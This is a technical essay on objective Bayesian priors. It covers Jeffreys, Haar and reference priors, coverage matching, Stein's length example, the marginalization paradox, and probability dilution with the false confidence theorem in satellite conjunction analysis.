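π(μ | x) ∝ [(n − 1)S² + n(μ − x̄)²]^(−(n+k−1)/2)

This is a Student t distribution with n + k − 2 degrees of freedom. The general rule therefore gives n degrees of freedom, and the independence prior gives n − 1, as in the classical t interval. Jeffreys objected to the general rule's result because standard practice removes one degree of freedom for each estimated parameter.

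With five measurements the difference is substantial:

| Prior | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for μ | Coverage of that interval | Coverage of the 95% upper bound for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/σ² (general rule) | 5 | x̄ ± 1.03 S | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| 1/σ (independence) | 4 | x̄ ± 1.24 S | 95% | 95% |

The general rule's interval is 17% shorter because its t distribution, with five degrees of freedom, has lighter tails (a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 2.78) and its posterior has a smaller scale (0.40 S instead of 0.45 S). With only two measurements, the interval's coverage for μ falls to 80%.

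### Left and right Haar priors

Changes of measurement units help explain why 1/σ works. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit replaces each x by 32 + 1.8x, and so μ by 32 + 1.8μ and σ by 1.8σ. More generally, changing the zero and the unit turns (μ, σ) into (a + bμ, bσ). The left Haar prior gives every region of parameter values the same weight before and after such a conversion. The conversion multiplies areas in the (μ, σ) plane by b², so the density must be 1/σ², the same as under Jeffreys's general rule.

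The prior 1/σ also gives the same conclusions in either unit, because a conversion multiplies all its weights by the constant b, which cancels in the posterior. Invariance to units is therefore no reason to prefer 1/σ² to 1/σ.

The right Haar prior comes from changing the units of the error instead. Each measurement can be written as x = μ + σe, where e is a standardised error. If we measure e from a new zero and in a new unit, so that e = a + be′, then x = (μ + aσ) + bσe′, and the parameters become (μ + aσ, bσ). With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, we would describe the same distribution by the point one standard deviation above the mean and by twice the standard deviation. The change of parameters multiplies areas by b rather than b², so the density that keeps every region's weight unchanged is 1/σ.

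Coverage depends on these errors, since they are the only source of variation when μ and σ are fixed. DiCiccio, Kuffner and Young (2016), in *A simple analysis of the exact probability matching prior*, use this to prove exact matching for every model of the form x = μ + σe with a known error density f. Let μ̂ and σ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimates, and define

q₁ = (μ̂ − μ)/σ̂ and q₂ = σ̂/σ

These are pivots, meaning that their distribution does not depend on μ or σ. Let rᵢ = (xᵢ − μ̂)/σ̂ be the standardised residuals. Among samples with the same residuals, the density of the pivots over repeated data is proportional to

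q₂^(n−1) ∏ f(q₂(q₁ + rᵢ))

The posterior density of (q₁, q₂) has the same product of f terms as the sampling density, so the two can differ only in the power of q₂. In the posterior, the likelihood contributes n to that power, the prior 1/σ^k contributes k, and the change of variables from (μ, σ) to (q₁, q₂) contributes −2. The total, n + k − 2, matches the sampling density's n − 1 only when k = 1. The left Haar prior has k = 2 and so gives an extra factor of q₂, which produces the extra degree of freedom in the normal case.

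This proof does not require a normal distribution. Berger and colleagues apply the prior to the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and obtain an exact 90% interval for its upper quartile. They remark that it would be virtually impossible to derive such an interval, with the right coverage for each pattern of residuals, by frequentist reasoning alone. *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) presents a theorem that contains both Lindley's result and Fraser's result that the right Haar prior reproduces Fisher's fiducial distribution in models with this kind of symmetry.

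Another weakness of the left Haar prior is that it often leads to inadmissible rules when there are several parameters, as *On predictive probability matching priors* (2008) notes. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well at every parameter value and better at some. These are good reasons to use 1/σ, but they concern its performance and do not show that it represents ignorance.

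### Matching priors and the Welch–Peers equation

Most models have neither structure, so exact matching is usually impossible. Statisticians instead choose a matching prior to make the coverage error shrink quickly as the sample grows. Under almost any smooth, positive prior, one-sided bounds have a coverage error of order 1/√n. A first-order matching prior reduces this to order 1/n, and a second-order one to order n^(−3/2).

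For exponential lifetimes with a flat prior on the mean θ, a 95% upper bound has coverage of 97.8% with 10 lifetimes and 96.5% with 40. The error shrinks at the weakest rate, so quadrupling the sample only about halves it. With the prior 1/θ, coverage is exactly 95% at both sample sizes.

*Objective Priors* (Ghosh, 2011) gives an intuitive reason why credible intervals from the Jeffreys prior should have close to their stated coverage in large samples. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is then roughly normal with variance 1/(nI(θ)), where I is the Fisher information in one observation. If we change the parameter to φ = ∫√I(θ) dθ, the variance becomes roughly 1/n whatever the value of φ. The problem is now approximately that of estimating a normal mean with known variance, for which a flat prior gives exactly calibrated posteriors, and a flat prior for φ is the Jeffreys prior for θ.

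Welch and Peers showed that no other prior will do. They took the posterior probability below the true θ and converted it to the normal value z with that probability below it. If the bounds have exact coverage, z has a standard normal distribution over repeated data. For a general prior π, they found that z is normal with variance 1, up to errors of order 1/n, but that its mean is

[½ d log I(θ)/dθ − d log π(θ)/dθ] / √(nI(θ))

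For the lifetimes with a flat prior this equals −1/√n, which predicts coverage of 97.5% and 96.4%, close to the exact figures. The mean is zero at every θ only if

d/dθ [π(θ)/√I(θ)] = 0

so π must be proportional to √I(θ). In regular one-parameter models with continuous data, the Jeffreys prior is therefore the only first-order matching prior. The binomial falls outside the result because its coverage jumps are themselves of order 1/√n. Welch and Peers stressed that they regarded π as a weight function for constructing confidence bounds, and not as a probability.

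At the next order, the variance of z also has to be right. This requires the skewness of the score, the derivative of the log likelihood, to be the same at every θ. If it varies, no prior is second-order matching. Ghosh's example of this is the correlation between two normal variables with known means and variances.

With several parameters, the matching equation depends on which parameter is of interest, and it usually has many solutions. For a normal mean, any prior that depends only on σ is first-order matching. Under 1/σ², the 95% t interval has a coverage error of 1.4 percentage points with 10 measurements and 0.3 with 40, so the error shrinks roughly like 1/n. This contradicts Ghosh's claim that all such priors are also second-order matching. *Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic* (2015) identifies 1/σ as the unique second-order matching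 prior, which agrees with the calculation.

### Why large samples hide the prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why even a poor prior often does little harm. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance 1/(nI(θ₀)), where θ₀ is the true value. More precisely, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set tends to zero in probability. Since the limit does not depend on the prior, two analysts with different priors get nearly the same posterior when n is large. Classical large-sample intervals use the same normal approximation, so the coverage of credible intervals tends to the stated level.

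The standard version assumes independent observations from a correct model with a fixed number of parameters. The true value θ₀ must lie inside the parameter space, not on its edge, and the prior density must be continuous and positive at θ₀. The likelihood must be smooth, with finite, positive Fisher information, and it must be possible, with enough data, to distinguish θ₀ from values far away.

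Under these conditions the likelihood concentrates in an interval about 1/√n wide. A smooth prior is almost constant across such a narrow interval, and a constant factor cancels in Bayes's theorem. At the next order, the prior contributes its relative slope at the estimate, divided by √n. Welch and Peers had to cancel this term.

The standard normal prior for a normal mean, with measurement error of standard deviation 1, had only 41% coverage at θ = 3 after a single measurement. With 100 measurements, coverage is 94% at θ = 3 but only 15% at θ = 30. The theorem guarantees eventual agreement for each fixed true value, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

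More data also don't help if each new group of observations adds a parameter. For example, a laboratory might measure each of many objects twice, with the same unknown error variance σ² but a different true value for each object. Ghosh shows that under Jeffreys's general rule, the posterior mean of σ² converges to half the true variance as the number of objects grows. The prior for n objects is (σ²)^(−n/2−1), so its influence grows as fast as that of the data. With a prior of 1/σ² instead, the posterior mean converges to the true variance.

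### A variance that changes slowly with the mean

Fraser's example shows what can remain wrong in an otherwise well-behaved problem with one parameter. A standardised estimate y is normal with mean θ and variance

σ²(θ) = 1 + γθ²/(2n)

The constant γ determines how quickly the variance changes, and θ stays moderate as n grows. An instrument whose error increases slightly for readings far from zero would behave like this. Following the argument for Lindley's condition, Fraser computes how fast a quantile of y moves with θ:

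dy/dθ ≈ 1 + γ(y − θ)θ/(2n)

A prior equal to this expression reproduces the confidence distribution up to errors of order n^(−3/2). But the expression contains y, so the prior depends on the data, and no relabelling removes that dependence.

Fraser then tries ordinary priors of the form exp(aθ/n + cθ²/(2n)). For a lower bound that claims probability β, the actual coverage is approximately

β − [γθ/2 + a + c(2θ + z_β)/2] φ(z_β)/n

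where φ is the standard normal density. Take γ = 1 and n = 10, so that the variance is 1.2 at θ = 2. With a flat prior, a 95% lower bound has coverage of about 94% at θ = 2 and 96% at θ = −2.

Choosing c = −γ/2 makes the coverage about 95.4% at every θ. To this order, this choice also gives the Jeffreys prior, since √I(θ) is approximately 1 − γθ²/(4n). Removing the remaining 0.4 percentage points requires a = γz_β/4, which is positive for a 95% lower bound, zero for the median and negative for a 5% lower bound, so no single prior removes the error at all three levels.

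An error of 0.4 points with n = 10 would rarely change a practical conclusion, although Fraser calls this impossibility "a stunning revelation". Robert is right that Bayesian and confidence bounds usually differ little in problems this close to a location model.

Welch and Peers had already found the general form of the correction in 1963, which uses a weight function that depends on the chosen level. They warned that bounds computed this way might be out of order, with a 90% upper bound above a 95% one. Each bound could then have nearly the right coverage, but no single probability distribution for θ would produce them all.

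## The length of a vector of means: one prior does not suit every question

A flat prior gives exactly calibrated bounds for one normal mean. In 1959 the statistician Charles Stein studied what the same prior implies about the combined size of many means. Each mean still has a calibrated posterior, but the posterior for their combined size can miss the true value in practically every data set.

### Stein's example

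Suppose x₁, …, x_p are independent measurements, each normal with its own unknown mean μᵢ and standard deviation 1. We want to estimate the squared length of the vector of means, θ = μ₁² + … + μ_p², which might be the total power of a signal that p sensors record. Let T = x₁² + … + x_p² be the squared length of the data.

Under flat priors, the posterior for μᵢ is normal with mean xᵢ and standard deviation 1. The expected square of any quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

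E(μᵢ² | x) = xᵢ² + 1 and therefore E(θ | x) = T + p

By the same rule, T averages θ + p over repeated data sets, because each xᵢ has mean μᵢ and variance 1. The posterior mean of θ, which is T + p, therefore averages θ + 2p. Subtracting p from T would give an estimate that is right on average, but the flat prior adds p instead.

When p = 100 and the true squared length θ is 100, T averages 200 and a typical posterior has a mean of 300. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) gives a posterior variance of 2p + 4T, which is 1,000 here, so the standard deviation is about 32. The 95% credible interval runs from about 241 to 365, and the posterior probability that θ is 100 or less is under one in a trillion. For the interval to reach down to 100, T would have to fall to about 34, more than six of its own standard deviations below its average, so the coverage is practically zero.

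Adding more means narrows the posterior for the average squared mean, θ/p, without making it more accurate. Berger and colleagues show that as p grows, this posterior concentrates sharply around the true value plus 2. A wide proper prior barely helps. Giving each mean a normal prior with variance 1,000 moves the posterior mean in the example from 300 to 299.5. Measuring each mean n times does help, reducing the overshoot in θ from 2p to 2p/n.

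This happens because random error lengthens a vector. In 100 dimensions, most of the error is at right angles to the true vector, so it adds to the length instead of cancelling. The data vector is therefore already longer than the vector of true means. Under the posterior, the means are distributed as the data plus another round of error, which lengthens the vector again.

A flat prior strongly favors long vectors of means, even though it seems uninformative about each mean. It weights each region by its volume, and doubling the radius of a ball in 100 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^100. Vectors of length up to 20 therefore get about 10^30 times as much prior weight as vectors of length up to 10.

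### Curvature in two dimensions

Fraser studied the same problem with only two means. A 90% lower bound from the posterior is a value that the true length exceeds with posterior probability 90%. Fraser computed the coverage of the 90%, 50% and 10% lower bounds and found that all three hold less often than claimed, at every true length. At a true length of 5, they hold about 86%, 42% and 6.5% of the time.

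The error comes from the curvature of the circle formed by all points of the same length. Suppose the observed length is 5 and we want the probability that the true length exceeds 6. The posterior is a round normal distribution centred on the observed point, and the probability is the share of it outside a circle of radius 6 around the origin. If the boundary were a straight line one standard deviation from the observed point, that share would be 16%. Because the circle curves towards the observed point, the share is about 18%.

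A confidence calculation centers the cloud on a true point 6 units from the origin and finds the share of the cloud inside a circle of radius 5. The circle curves away from the cloud, so the share is only about 14%. This is below 16%, whereas the Bayesian answer is above it.

For large ρ, the discrepancy with p means is about (p − 1)/ρ standard errors, or 1/ρ with two means. It shrinks as each mean is measured more often, but only at the rate 1/√n, the slowest of the rates for matching error. The distance between two satellites has the same geometry.

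### How to construct a reference prior

Bernardo's reference priors depend on the question being asked. *Reference Analysis* (Bernardo, 2005) describes them as consensus priors for scientific communication, not as anyone's beliefs.

**Expected information.** For a model with one parameter θ and a proper prior π, the information that an experiment can be expected to add is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior:

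I(π) = ∫∫ π(θ) p(x | θ) log[π(θ | x) / π(θ)] dx dθ

A prior that puts all its weight on one value makes the expected information zero, because no data can change it. The prior that maximizes the expected information would be the natural default, but for a fixed sample size it is usually discrete, with all its weight on a few separate values that change with the sample size. Few people would accept such a prior for a continuous quantity.

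Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole experiment k times and letting k grow. Unlimited repetition would reveal θ completely, so it would supply all the information about θ that the prior lacks. Bernardo calls this the missing information, and the reference prior is the prior that maximises it.

**The limit.** Let tₖ be the data from k repetitions, and let log fₖ(θ) be the average log posterior density at θ when θ is the true value. The expected information is then

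∫ π(θ) log[fₖ(θ) / π(θ)] dθ

which is largest when π is proportional to fₖ. This looks circular, since fₖ depends on a posterior and therefore on a prior. But with many repetitions the prior hardly affects the posterior, so any convenient starting prior will do. Because fₖ itself usually grows without limit, the definition uses ratios, with θ₀ as an arbitrary fixed value:

π(θ) = lim fₖ(θ) / fₖ(θ₀) as k → ∞

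In regular problems the posterior after k repetitions is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(kI(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. The peak height of that density is proportional to √I(θ), so the reference prior for a single parameter is the Jeffreys prior. The formula also works in some problems where Fisher information is undefined, and gives 1/θ for measurements uniform between 0 and θ. Bernardo's original argument was partly heuristic, and Berger and colleagues gave the first rigorous general definition in 2009.

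**The ordering of parameters.** With several parameters, maximising the information about all of them together often leads back to Jeffreys's general rule and its poor results. The reference method goes one step at a time:

1. Hold the parameter of interest fixed and find the reference prior for the nuisance parameters.
2. Average the model over that prior, which leaves a model with only the parameter of interest.
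3. Find the reference prior for the parameter of interest in this reduced model.
4. Multiply the two priors together.

If the prior in the first step is improper, the averaged model is not a probability distribution. The method therefore uses bounded ranges for the parameters and lets the ranges grow. With more than two parameters, the analyst has to rank them. In *Bayesian Reference Analysis*, Bernardo (1998) advises ranking them by their importance to the question, but acknowledges that no formal theory guides the choice.

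### The reference prior for the length

A vector of two means has a length ρ and an angle. At a fixed length, the data are equally informative about every angle, so the first step gives a uniform prior over angles, which is proper. The measurement error along the vector is always 1, so the data are also equally informative about every length, and the last steps give a flat prior for ρ.

With p means the argument is the same, with a uniform prior over directions and a flat prior for length. The vectors of length ρ form a sphere whose area is proportional to ρ^(p−1), and the prior must spread its weight over that area. The density for the vector of means is therefore

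π(μ) ∝ 1 / |μ|^(p−1)

This exactly removes the factor ρ^(p−1) that the flat prior gives to long vectors.

In the example with p = 100 and T = 200, the reference posterior for θ has a mean of about 101 and a 95% interval from about 55 to 153. A method without a prior gives nearly the same interval, from 57 to 153, by keeping the values of θ for which T = 200 is not in either 2.5% tail. This method doesn't need the direction of the vector of means because, as *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) notes, the distribution of T depends on the vector only through its length.

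Coverage is good when the vector is clearly longer than zero. With 100 means and a true squared length of 100, one-sided 95% bounds have coverage within about half a percentage point of 95%. With two means and a true length of 5, the coverage of the 90%, 50% and 10% lower bounds matches their stated levels to the nearest percentage point.

The bounds fail when the true length is near zero. With two means, the reference prior gives a 50% lower bound of 0.67 even when the observed length is zero, and longer observations give higher bounds. The bound is therefore always too high when the true length is below 0.67. The corresponding figure under the flat prior is 1.18, so the reference prior reduces the problem but does not remove it. Bernardo's 1998 monograph says that reference posteriors have consistently had attractive coverage, even in small samples, but that nobody had established a general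 result.

### A different prior for each question

A drawback of this method is that the prior changes with the question, even when the model and the data stay the same. In Stein's example, the reference prior for each separate mean is flat. The 100 separate posteriors imply an expected squared length of 300, but the reference posterior for the length gives 101, so nobody could coherently hold both sets of probabilities.

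The area of a rectangular field is a similar case. If a surveyor measures the sides α and β with normal error, the reference prior for either side alone is flat. With n measurements of α and m of β, the reference prior for the area αβ is proportional to √(nα² + mβ²), so it depends on how often the surveyor measured each side. Stein had proposed the version for n = m because it gives good coverage.

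Bernardo met a more striking case in the Galápagos Islands. Zoologists had examined 225 turtles on an isolated island, and all of them differed from mainland turtles in the same way. They wanted to know how likely it was that every turtle on the island had this feature. If the question is how many turtles have it, the reference prior gives equal probability to every number from 0 to the population size N. The posterior probability that all of them have it is then 226/(N + 1), or about 2% for a population of 10,000. If the question is whether all of them have it, the reference prior gives "all" a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the other numbers, which raises the posterior probability to about 99.6%.

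Bernardo prefers the second answer, which fits what zoologists would tend to conclude. He insists that an analyst's beliefs should not depend on what the analyst wants to know, and that reference priors do not describe beliefs. This avoids the charge of inconsistency but makes the 99.6% hard to use. Most of the difference between 2% and 99.6% comes from giving "all" a prior probability of one half, and a zoologist who acts on the result needs a reason to think that one half is about right.

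### Proposals for one overall prior

In many studies, researchers use the same data to answer several questions, and a forecast may depend on every parameter at once. Berger and colleagues therefore look for one prior that does reasonably well for all the questions. In the easiest cases, the reference prior is the same for each parameter of interest. For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is 1/σ whether the parameter of interest is μ or σ.

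When the reference priors differ, Berger and colleagues take a simple family of priors and pick the one whose posteriors come closest to the separate reference posteriors. This is the method that gave 1/m imaginary observations per category for sparse tables. They also applied it to a normal distribution with questions about μ, σ and μ/σ. Among priors of the form 1/σ^a, the best value of a was close to 1, so they recommend 1/σ again. The choice of prior depends on which questions are included and how much weight each one gets.

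Averaging the priors is less reliable. The model for two correlated normal variables has two right Haar priors, and each works for one variable's mean and standard deviation but not for the other's. The ordinary average of these priors is worse than either alone. Berger and colleagues recommend the geometric mean for this model, which is the square root of the priors' product. They treat averaging as a way to find candidates for testing, since an average of good priors is not guaranteed to be good.

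### Hierarchical models

The usual remedy is a hierarchical model, which treats the means as draws from a population and estimates the population's spread. For Stein's example, suppose that each μᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance τ². Averaging over the means gives each xᵢ a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + τ². The only remaining parameter is τ², and its reference prior is proportional to 1/(1 + τ²).

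With 100 measurements and T = 200, the average of xᵢ² is 2, so τ² is probably close to 1. If it is exactly 1, the posterior for each μᵢ is normal with mean xᵢ/2 and variance 1/2. The expected squared length is then 200/4 + 100/2 = 100, the true value. The posterior standard deviation of the squared length is about 25 once uncertainty about τ² is included.

Halving each measurement also improves the estimates of the means as a group. If the true squared length is 100, the expected total squared error falls from 100 to 50. But not every mean benefits equally. With τ² = 1, each mean has the standard normal prior whose 95% interval had only 41% coverage at a true value of 3. The hierarchical model therefore gives good inferences about the length but poorly calibrated intervals for individual means far from the rest.

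It also replaces an arbitrary assumption with one that people can examine. Treating the means as draws from one population is sensible when they come from the same treatment in 100 similar hospitals, but less so when they describe 100 unrelated quantities.

### Why a "vague" prior on a variance can swamp the data

A hierarchical model still needs a prior for the variance between groups. Suppose that the group means come from a normal population with unknown mean ξ and variance τ², with a flat prior for ξ. For m groups with one measurement each, let s² be the sum of squared deviations of the measurements from their average. The likelihood for τ² is then proportional to

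(1 + τ²)^(−(m−1)/2) exp[−s² / (2(1 + τ²))]

The prior 1/τ² gives an improper posterior for the between-group variance τ², although analysts commonly use the same form, 1/σ², for an ordinary variance σ². Both priors have infinite mass near zero. With direct measurements, the likelihood of σ² falls to zero as σ² approaches zero, which cancels that mass. The likelihood of τ² stays positive at zero because measurement error alone could have produced all the differences between groups, so the posterior also has infinite mass near zero.

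Many analysts replace 1/τ² with an inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to (τ²)^(−1−ε) exp(−ε/τ²) for small ε. This prior is proper, so the software returns an answer. But as ε shrinks, the prior approaches 1/τ² and more of the posterior for τ² collects near zero. Berger and colleagues warn that the data have essentially no effect on such a posterior and that using a proper prior only hides the problem.

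Their example has five groups and s² = 5. The likelihood is highest at τ² = 0.25 but is still more than half its maximum at τ² = 2, so the data provide little information about τ².

| Prior for τ² | Posterior probability that τ² is below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.001 | 55% |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.000001 | 77% |
| 1/√τ² | 17% |

An analyst who makes ε smaller to be more neutral thus becomes more confident that the groups are nearly identical. The warning that the data are ignored is strictly true only in the limit as ε goes to zero, and the posterior approaches that limit slowly. If the groups differ more, with s² = 20, the posterior for ε = 0.001 gives values below 0.1 a probability of only 2%. The danger is greatest when there are few groups and they differ little, which is also when people most need the model to represent their uncertainty.

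For the variance τ², Berger and colleagues recommend the prior 1/√τ², which is flat in the standard deviation τ. A prior that is too diffuse produces inadmissible estimates, meaning that some other rule can improve on them, so they choose one that is as diffuse as possible without this defect. In Stein's problem, if the population mean is fixed at zero, averaging over this prior gives exactly 1/|μ|^(p−1), the reference prior for the length.

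### The marginalization paradox

In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that, with an improper prior, two calculations that both look correct can give different answers. Bernardo illustrates their result with the ratio φ = μ/σ, where n measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ.

One analyst has all the data and uses the prior 1/σ. Her posterior for φ turns out to depend on the data only through

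t = Σxᵢ / √(Σxᵢ²)

The distribution of t over repeated data depends only on φ. A second analyst who sees only t should therefore be able to combine its likelihood with some prior π(φ) and get the same posterior, but no such prior exists.

To see why, write ω for √(Σxᵢ²)/σ. Integrating out σ gives these two posteriors, each up to a constant:

First analyst: exp(−nφ²/2) ∫ ω^(n−2) exp(−ω²/2 + φtω) dω

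Second analyst: π(φ) exp(−nφ²/2) ∫ ω^(n−1) exp(−ω²/2 + φtω) dω

If t = 0, neither integral depends on φ, so the posteriors agree only if π(φ) is constant. For any other t, the ratio of the integrals changes with φ, so the posteriors disagree if π(φ) is constant.

If the first analyst uses 1/σ² instead, her power of ω becomes n − 1 and the disagreement disappears. The reference prior for φ, which is 1/σ² multiplied by (1 + φ²/2)^(−1/2), also removes it. Bernardo requires any objective method to avoid such disagreements, and takes the 1973 result as proof that no single non-informative prior can suit every question in a model.

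The prior 1/σ has better coverage. It gives exact bounds for μ − cσ at any fixed c, and φ is below c exactly when μ − cσ is below zero, so its bounds for φ are exact too. The second analyst cannot match them with any prior on φ, because t and φ do not meet Lindley's condition for posterior and confidence distributions to agree. In Stein's example, an analyst who sees only the observed length and uses the prior ρ^(p−1) gets the same posterior as one who sees all the data, so there is no paradox, but that posterior is badly calibrated. The presence or absence of the paradox therefore does not show whether a posterior's bounds are reliable.

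The disagreement cannot occur with proper priors, because the second analyst's posterior is then an average of the first analyst's posteriors over all data sets with the same t. Cutting off the improper prior at some large scale restores this agreement. But for a given φ, the prior 1/σ makes σ uniform up to the cutoff, so the cutoff affects a substantial share of the data sets with any given t. Moving the cutoff further out does not reduce that share, and the same is true in the whole-number example of Fraser, Monette and Ng.

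Jaynes replied in 1980 that the two analysts have different information. The first knows that the problem involves σ and has a prior for it, while the second knows only about φ, so he saw no contradiction in their different conclusions. Dawid, Stone and Zidek rejected this in a published comment, and the exchange ended without agreement. Jaynes is right that probabilities depend on background information, but his reply does not explain why an analyst who shares the first one's prior, and then learns only t, cannot reach the first one's posterior by the ordinary rules of probability. Nobody disputes the algebra, but it remains open whether the result counts against improper priors in general or only against using the same one for every question.

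## Satellite collision risk and the false confidence theorem

Satellite operators often need to know whether a satellite and another object will pass within a fixed distance of each other. They usually answer this with a flat-prior posterior for the two-dimensional vector between the objects at their closest approach. As in Stein's example, such a posterior tends to overstate the vector's length, which makes satellites look safer than they are.

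### How operators compute a collision probability

Tracking data give an estimate of each object's position and velocity, with a covariance matrix that describes the errors. Engineers call a predicted close pass a conjunction. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, describe the standard calculation:

1. Subtract one estimated position from the other and combine the errors. This gives a three-dimensional normal distribution for the gap at closest approach.
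2. Drop the direction of relative motion, which mainly concerns the timing of the pass. This leaves a two-dimensional normal distribution, centred on the estimated gap.
3. Treat both objects as spheres and add their radii to get R. The collision probability is the share of the normal distribution that lies within a disc of radius R around zero.

If the estimated gap is y with covariance Σ, this calculation treats the true gap θ as normal with mean y and covariance Σ. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* notes that this distribution is the posterior from a flat prior on θ.

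Researchers developed the method for the Space Shuttle programme by 1992. Operators typically move a satellite when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000, according to Hejduk, Snow and Newman's *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, a 2019 paper from NASA's conjunction programme. Many operators compare the probability with this threshold without regarding the comparison as a statistical problem.

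### Probability dilution

Suppose that the error has the same standard deviation S in both directions, and let D be the length of the estimated gap. When R is small compared with S, the normal density hardly changes across the disc, so the collision probability is roughly the density at the disc's centre times its area:

p ≈ (R²/2S²) exp(−D²/2S²)

As S grows, the exponential factor rises because the disc is fewer standard deviations from the estimate. The first factor falls because the distribution spreads over a larger area. The product peaks at S = D/√2 and then declines towards zero. For an estimated gap of 5R, the probabilities are:

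| Position error S | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1.6R | 0.2% |
| 3.5R | 1.5% |
| 20R | 0.12% |
| 160R | 0.002% |

Past the peak, worse data lower the computed risk. Engineers call this probability dilution.

For a given S, the probability is highest when the estimated gap is zero, and it then equals exactly

1 − exp(−R²/2S²)

At S = 10R, the posterior probability of a collision cannot exceed 0.5%, so even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the posterior probability that the satellites will miss each other is 99.5%. Errors this large are normal, because satellites are metres across and position errors are usually hundreds of metres.

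The formula would be right in a case that Balch and colleagues imagine. Two satellites would be certain to collide, but one is tumbling and fires a thruster that pushes it in a random direction. A stronger push widens the distribution of possible positions and makes a miss more likely. Poor tracking data also widen the distribution, but without changing the satellites' paths.

The reference prior for a length, which is flat in distance, reduces dilution but doesn't prevent it. Under this prior, the collision probability can't exceed about 8% at S = 10R or 0.8% at S = 100R, where S is the standard deviation of the position error and R is the combined radius of the two objects. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) gives an example with R = 2, S = 100 and an observed distance of 1. The observed distance is less than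 R, which indicates a collision, but the reference posterior gives a collision a probability of 1.6%, and the prior that is flat in position gives it almost zero.

### How many collisions a threshold misses

An operator who knows about dilution can respond to low collision probabilities. According to Balch and colleagues, NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis group (CARA) ignored conjunctions with a probability below 1 in 10 million and treated those above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often the probability would exceed the upper threshold when the satellites were really on a collision course.

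The computed probability is roughly the ceiling multiplied by exp(−D²/2S²). For a head-on collision, where the true gap is zero, that exponential is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 over repeated tracking data. The chance of missing the collision is therefore the threshold divided by the ceiling, or 100% if the ceiling is below the threshold.

| Position error S | Ceiling | Head-on collisions missed at 4.4 in 10,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 |
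|---|---|---|---|
| 10R | 0.50% | 9% | 2% |
| 20R | 0.125% | 35% | 8% |
| 30R | 0.056% | 79% | 18% |
| 50R | 0.020% | 100% | 50% |
| 100R | 0.005% | 100% | 100% |

These figures agree with the detection rates that Balch and colleagues report, 91.2% at S = 10R and 64.8% at S = 20R. Above about S = 34R, no data could bring the computed collision probability up to the high-risk threshold. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is a position error of about 170 metres. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10,000 raises the limit to about 71R.

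No single threshold keeps the rate of missed collisions constant, because S differs from one conjunction to the next. Balch and colleagues conclude that the collision probability could serve as a test statistic, with a separate threshold for each conjunction, but not as a direct measure of risk.

### Low probabilities can be right on average

A contributor to an online discussion, *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, sees no paradox here. Collisions are rare for any given pair of satellites, so someone who knows nothing about a pair should give a collision a low probability. Hejduk and colleagues make a similar point about two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both are somewhere in it, they are probably not side by side, even though we have no observation showing that they are apart.

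A worked example shows how much of this is right. Suppose that true gaps are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1,000R, that S is 20R, and that 100 million conjunctions occur. About 100 of them are collisions. The 4.4-in-10,000 threshold flags about 83,500 conjunctions, of which 65 are collisions. The collision rate in the flagged group is 0.078%, the same as the group's average computed probability. The probabilities are calibrated on average, but the rule misses the other 35 collisions.

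This works because the flat prior matches the assumed population. A flat prior weights each region by its area, so it gives a collision a very low probability before any tracking data arrive. Collisions are in fact rare, but a prior that reflects this should be estimated from orbital traffic. A flat prior may approximate such a prior over a few kilometres, but it would be badly wrong for two satellites that fly in formation, or for objects whose orbits make close passes unusually likely. Anyone who reads the computed probability as a long-run collision rate therefore has to check the prior against data on real conjunctions.

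### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation add up to 1. When the data are poor, an analyst has little reason to believe in a collision and so gives it a low probability. The rest must then go to "no collision", which the data don't support either.

They prove that every ordinary posterior has this weakness for some hypotheses. Let θ be the true value of the parameter. Assume that the posterior always has a density and that this density has a finite maximum for almost every data set. Then for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

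Pr_θ{ posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α } ≥ p

Here Pr_θ is the probability over repeated data sets when θ is the true value. In words, however high a probability someone requires before being confident, some false hypothesis reaches it in nearly all data sets.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The maximum of the posterior density varies with the data. Choose a number η that it stays at or below in at least a share p of data sets.
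2. Draw a ball B around θ with volume α/η. In those data sets, the posterior probability of B is at most η × α/η = α.
3. Let A be everything outside B. It does not contain θ, and its posterior probability is at least 1 − α.

A single normal measurement with standard deviation 1 and a constant prior on its mean θ illustrates false confidence. The posterior density never exceeds 0.399, so an interval of width 0.125 centred on the true value never receives more than 5% posterior probability. The false hypothesis that θ lies outside this interval therefore receives at least 95% in every data set, even though the 95% posterior credible intervals have exact coverage. With 100 measurements, the same is true of an interval one-tenth as wide.

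The proof does not use the prior, so a better default prior cannot avoid the result. The theorem also covers methods without a prior if they turn data into an ordinary probability distribution for the parameter. However, it treats the true value as fixed. If θ is instead drawn from a known population, and that population's distribution is used as the prior, the posterior remains calibrated on average.

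### Does the theorem concern only trivial hypotheses?

The online discussion compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. The comparison is fair, because the proof builds its false hypothesis around the true value. But it does not refute the satellite example, because the satellites' sizes fix the collision disc before anyone collects data.

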